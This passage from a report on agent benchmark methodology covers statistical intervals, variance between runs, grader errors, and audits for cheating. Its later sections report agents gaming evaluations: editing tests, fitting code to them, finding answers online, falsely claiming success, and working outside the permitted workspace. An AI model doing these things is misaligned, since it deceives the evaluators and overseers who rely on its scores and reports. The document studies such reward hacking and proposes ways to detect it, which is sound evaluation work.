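4.3 × √26 ≈ 22 points

Halving the interval would take four times as many tasks (104). More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow it. When the researchers resampled attempts as well as tasks, no interval changed by more than 0.3 points.

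To see the trade-off, suppose that single attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of r = 20 points. Some of the 22-point spread then comes from luck that eight attempts have not averaged out, and the tasks themselves differ by about s = 21 points. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the interval is

±1.96 · √((s² + r²/k) / n)

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | 95% interval (points) |
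|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 26 | ±11.1 |
| 26 | 8 | 208 | ±8.4 |
| 26 | 16 | 416 | ±8.2 |
| 52 | 4 | 208 | ±6.2 |
| 104 | 2 | 208 | ±4.8 |
| 104 | 8 | 832 | ±4.2 |

For the same 208 attempts, 104 tasks give a much narrower interval than 26. But someone has to build the other 78 tasks. If a new task costs C and one more attempt at a task costs c, the best number of attempts per task is

k = (r/s) · √(C/c)

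One attempt by each of the fourteen models costs about $1,037. Three attempts per model are best if a finished task costs $10,000 to build, and eight are best if it costs about $71,000. The higher figure could be realistic when experts build fifteen tasks for each one accepted.

Repeats matter more when the question is only which agent does better on these 26 tasks. The ±8.4 points reflect the uncertainty in generalizing from these tasks to similar ones. Without that generalization, differences between tasks can be ignored, and repeats remove most of the remaining error. Comparing agents task by task also narrows the interval for the difference between them. The separate intervals for Fable 5.2 and Astra overlap, and treating them as independent would give the 10.4-point lead an interval of ±11.4. The task-by-task comparison reduces this to ±6.7, which excludes zero.

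More hidden cases help when the score depends on which cases the task's author picked. Every attempt at *OWE-Bench*'s aircraft task faces the same 34 flights, so repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative set. The researchers tested the finished designs on 170 new flights each, with no further model charges. On the new flights, choosing a design by its development score still beat choosing at random by 0.167, compared with 0.200 originally. But extra cases can take a lot of compute. Grading one submission to a task on attention kernels takes about 1.5 GPU-hours for 48 workloads.

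A pilot can show whether to spend the budget on more hidden cases, repeats or tasks. If the same file gets a different score on a second set of hidden cases, the author needs more cases. If one agent's scores vary between repeated runs, more repeats will help. If the better agent changes from task to task, more tasks will help.

Shorter runs save money but can change the ranking. At an eighth of the time limit, Astra led Fable 5.2 by 27.6% to 22.1%, but at the full limit Fable led by 54.6% to 44.2%. The stated limit can affect scores even when most runs don't need the extra time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. In a test on five tasks, one full-length run also scored 5.7 points higher than whichever of two half-length runs looked better. A benchmark author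 who is short of money should reduce the number of attempts before shortening the runs, and publish the time limit with the scores.

### How much a score changes between runs

On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business web software, the same model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across repeated runs. The software started from an identical state each time, so the difference came from the agent's choices.

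Such swings partly cancel over many tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the remaining variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each combination of three models, two agent harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst scores in ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

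Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well a model performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, so an author shouldn't use zero just to reduce noise.

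The standard deviation of a full run was often around 1.5 points, so single runs of two equally good agents can differ by 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 3 points, an author needs about four runs of each agent. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine. On a benchmark with 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about three times as large. The models in this study were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so these figures are only a starting point for planning a pilot.

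Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that solves a task in three of five runs has a pass@2 of 0.9 and a pass^2 of 0.3. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and only 15.5% every time.

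The average is the best headline figure. Someone who needs an agent to work unattended should look at pass^k. A high pass@k is useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, for example by running tests.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

An unstable result is one reason to doubt a pass. Sediqin and colleagues combine it with three others in the Trust Layer, software that examines scores a benchmark has already recorded. It applies four checks:

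1. **Re-grading.** It runs the task's own grader again on the saved output, which must pass again.
2. **Source of the answer.** It uses the reference answer to find the values that earned credit. It then looks for them in the output of the agent's commands, the files it read and the text it typed. A correct value that the agent wrote without computing or reading it fails, as does one copied from the prompt when the task required a calculation. Three votes by GPT-5.5 settle unclear cases.
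3. **Completion claim.** The pass fails if the agent claimed success although re-grading and a concrete defect show otherwise.
4. **Stability.** Five runs of the task must all end in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail).

The researchers tested five agents on each of two benchmarks, using 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks, and all 66 from Terminal-Bench 4.0. A pass counts as trusted only if it clears all four checks. A pass can fail several checks, so the rows overlap.

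| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed on the source of the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Failed on the completion claim | 7 | 12 |
| Failed on stability | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Requiring a pass to clear all four checks produces a low total even when each check is moderately easy to clear. If the failures were independent, the rates in the table would leave 26% and 45% of passes, close to the totals the researchers found. The passes that failed a check were not necessarily fraudulent or wrong.

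Missing evidence also counts as failure. On Agents' Last Exam, 11 of the 34 re-grading failures were passes that the researchers could not re-grade, and nine of the 31 failures on the check of the answer's source were cases with no verdict. Leaving out tasks whose grader could not run offline raises the trusted share to 19 of 74, or 25.7%.

The stability check is especially strict, since an agent that passes a task 90% of the time passes five runs in a row only 59% of the time. Oddly, five failures also count as stable, so one Gemini pass was treated as trusted although all five repeats scored zero. Requiring the repeats to match the recorded band would leave 18 passes.

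Sediqin and colleagues concede that five runs are a small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one series of runs, and on 46.0% in another series that used 50 of the same tasks. They also stress that an untraceable answer does not prove an intention to cheat. Their check usually misses invented values that the agent's code prints. When they planted correct answers in clean runs, it caught 36 of 38 that appeared without a source, but only two of 45 that code had written. The check is more reliable when it flags a run. They confirmed every flag they checked by hand, including 63 on Agents' Last Exam and all 24 on Terminal-Bench.

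The re-grading and stability checks need no model judge, and they account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. A benchmark author could start with these two checks and publish each result separately, since a pass that fails only on stability needs more runs, while one that fails re-grading may mean the grader is broken.

### Grading errors that look like ordinary scores

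A broken grader often produces a believable score instead of an error message. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* examined HAL, the public leaderboard whose logs mixed the grader's actions with the agents', and found that many episodes had never reached the grader.

HAL ran nine models in two agent harnesses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, where the grader starts only when a conversation formally ends. One harness was written for the benchmark, and 98% of its episodes were graded. The other, a general-purpose harness, often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. Only 51% of its episodes were graded, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower. Grading its missing episodes raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap.

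Much of that gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, where τ-bench passes any agent that leaves the data unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. Still, HAL had recorded 23 episodes on those tasks as failures even though they contained the required change.

Missing output can distort other benchmarks in the same way. In Shahidi and colleagues' comparison, 10% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7% of GPT-5.5's produced nothing and counted as failures. Counting only the tasks on which both models delivered a patch reduces GPT-5.5's lead from 5.3 points to 3.9. Some empty runs may be the agent's fault, so an author should tell readers how many there were rather than just drop them. *OWE-Bench* reports that 91% of its runs ended with the agent's own submission and 7% reached the time limit without one. The other 2% ended in a technical failure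 or in an unknown way.

Regrading old work with a new version of the grader can also change the scores. In τ²-bench, an announced repair to the banking grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. Applying the new criteria to four older files reversed 77 of 800 verdicts.

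In the worst case, which involved telecom tasks, the re-grading program used the agent's name to detect a special mode, but four saved files recorded the agent under a slightly different name. The program therefore rebuilt the environment without some of the tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. It printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score.

The study proposes a simple check for each error:

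| Error | What to publish or record |
|---|---|
| Ungraded episodes stored as failures | The share of episodes that the grader scored |
| Model calls counted twice in the cost | Cost from top-level calls only, and its ratio to the cost of all logged calls |
| Grader's actions in the agent's log | Who carried out each action |
| Scores from different grader versions | The version of the grader and task data, and every verdict that a re-grade changes |

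The second error matters for budgets. HAL's reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. Both prices are believable, so only the ratio between them would have revealed the mistake.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, but left the stored numbers unchanged. The study therefore also recommends putting a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, where users of the data will find it. For a recomputing grader, an author can also rerun the trial submissions and a set of saved agent submissions after every update, and should explain any changed verdict before using the new version for scoring.

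### Reading the trajectories

None of these checks can reliably show how an agent reached its result. Someone has to read the trajectories to find out, and long tasks produce too many for people to read unaided.

CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, built a tool in 2025 that uses language models for the first reading. Three models receive the trajectory, a description of the task, and examples of cheating to look for. According to NIST, each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed each successful case.

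| Benchmark | Tasks | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 40 | GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3 read a later version of the code in two passing runs; o4-mini passed five tasks with code fitted to the tests |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known flaws | 15 | Several models achieved the required effect without using the intended flaw |

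In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o had to make a server hang by exploiting a particular bug. It instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader passed it. Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model guessed at a Cybench answer at least once, but no guess was correct. Several models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restored the originals before scoring.

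Removing the five o4-mini cases would change its SWE-bench Verified score by only about one percentage point. But CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases. The data also came from old runs with different numbers of attempts per model, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking models.

Fixed rules are a cheaper alternative when the benchmark's author knows what to look for, such as reading a forbidden file. When Thaman checked flagged runs by hand, 94% had been flagged correctly. He found no misses among 50 unflagged runs, but with a sample that small, the rules could still be missing reward hacking in almost 6% of unflagged runs. Since most runs are unflagged, the true rate of reward hacking at Thaman's baseline could be nearly twice the measured 6.5%. Rules and model reviewers make different mistakes, so it makes sense to use both.

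Reading runs can also reveal ordinary faults. CAISI found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file that agents could open. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends looking for broken tools and faulty tasks as well as cheating, and not only when a benchmark is new. If people can read only a sample, about 150 randomly chosen runs have a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 2% of runs. They should also read unusually short passing runs and the runs behind sudden jumps in score, where shortcuts are more likely.

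### Setting the score to zero

Once a reviewer has confirmed a case of reward hacking, the benchmark can lower the score or report the finding separately. *OWE-Bench* gives a run zero if the agent intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the graded file, which happened in eight runs. Thaman and the Trust Layer leave the original result unchanged and publish their findings beside it.

Scoring cheated tasks as zero keeps agents from gaining by cheating and gives readers one simple ranking, but it mixes ability with conduct. Suppose agent A passes 70% of tasks honestly, while agent B passes 80% but uses shortcuts on tasks worth 10 of those points. Both then score 70%. Without the shortcuts, agent B might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as o3 did when Thaman removed the index file. Its corrected score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, and it doesn't show that the agent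 cheated.

Deciding whether to set a score to zero also takes judgment. Ten of the 38 exploit attempts in *OWE-Bench* reused published example designs, which the researchers call the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Two of the eight scores set to zero were for keeping temporary data in memory outside the permitted workspace, and nobody measured how much this had helped. If 6% of automatic flags were wrong, as in Thaman's sample, setting every flagged score to zero without a human check would penalize some legitimate runs.

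The best arrangement is to publish the original score, the score with confirmed cheats set to zero, and a list of the affected runs. *OWE-Bench* comes close by releasing the original grades with its audit data. Failed attempts to cheat belong in the list, but their scores need no correction. When several agents use the same loophole, as on CVE-Bench, the author should repair the task and rerun every agent, because setting scores to zero would leave the loophole open for the next model.
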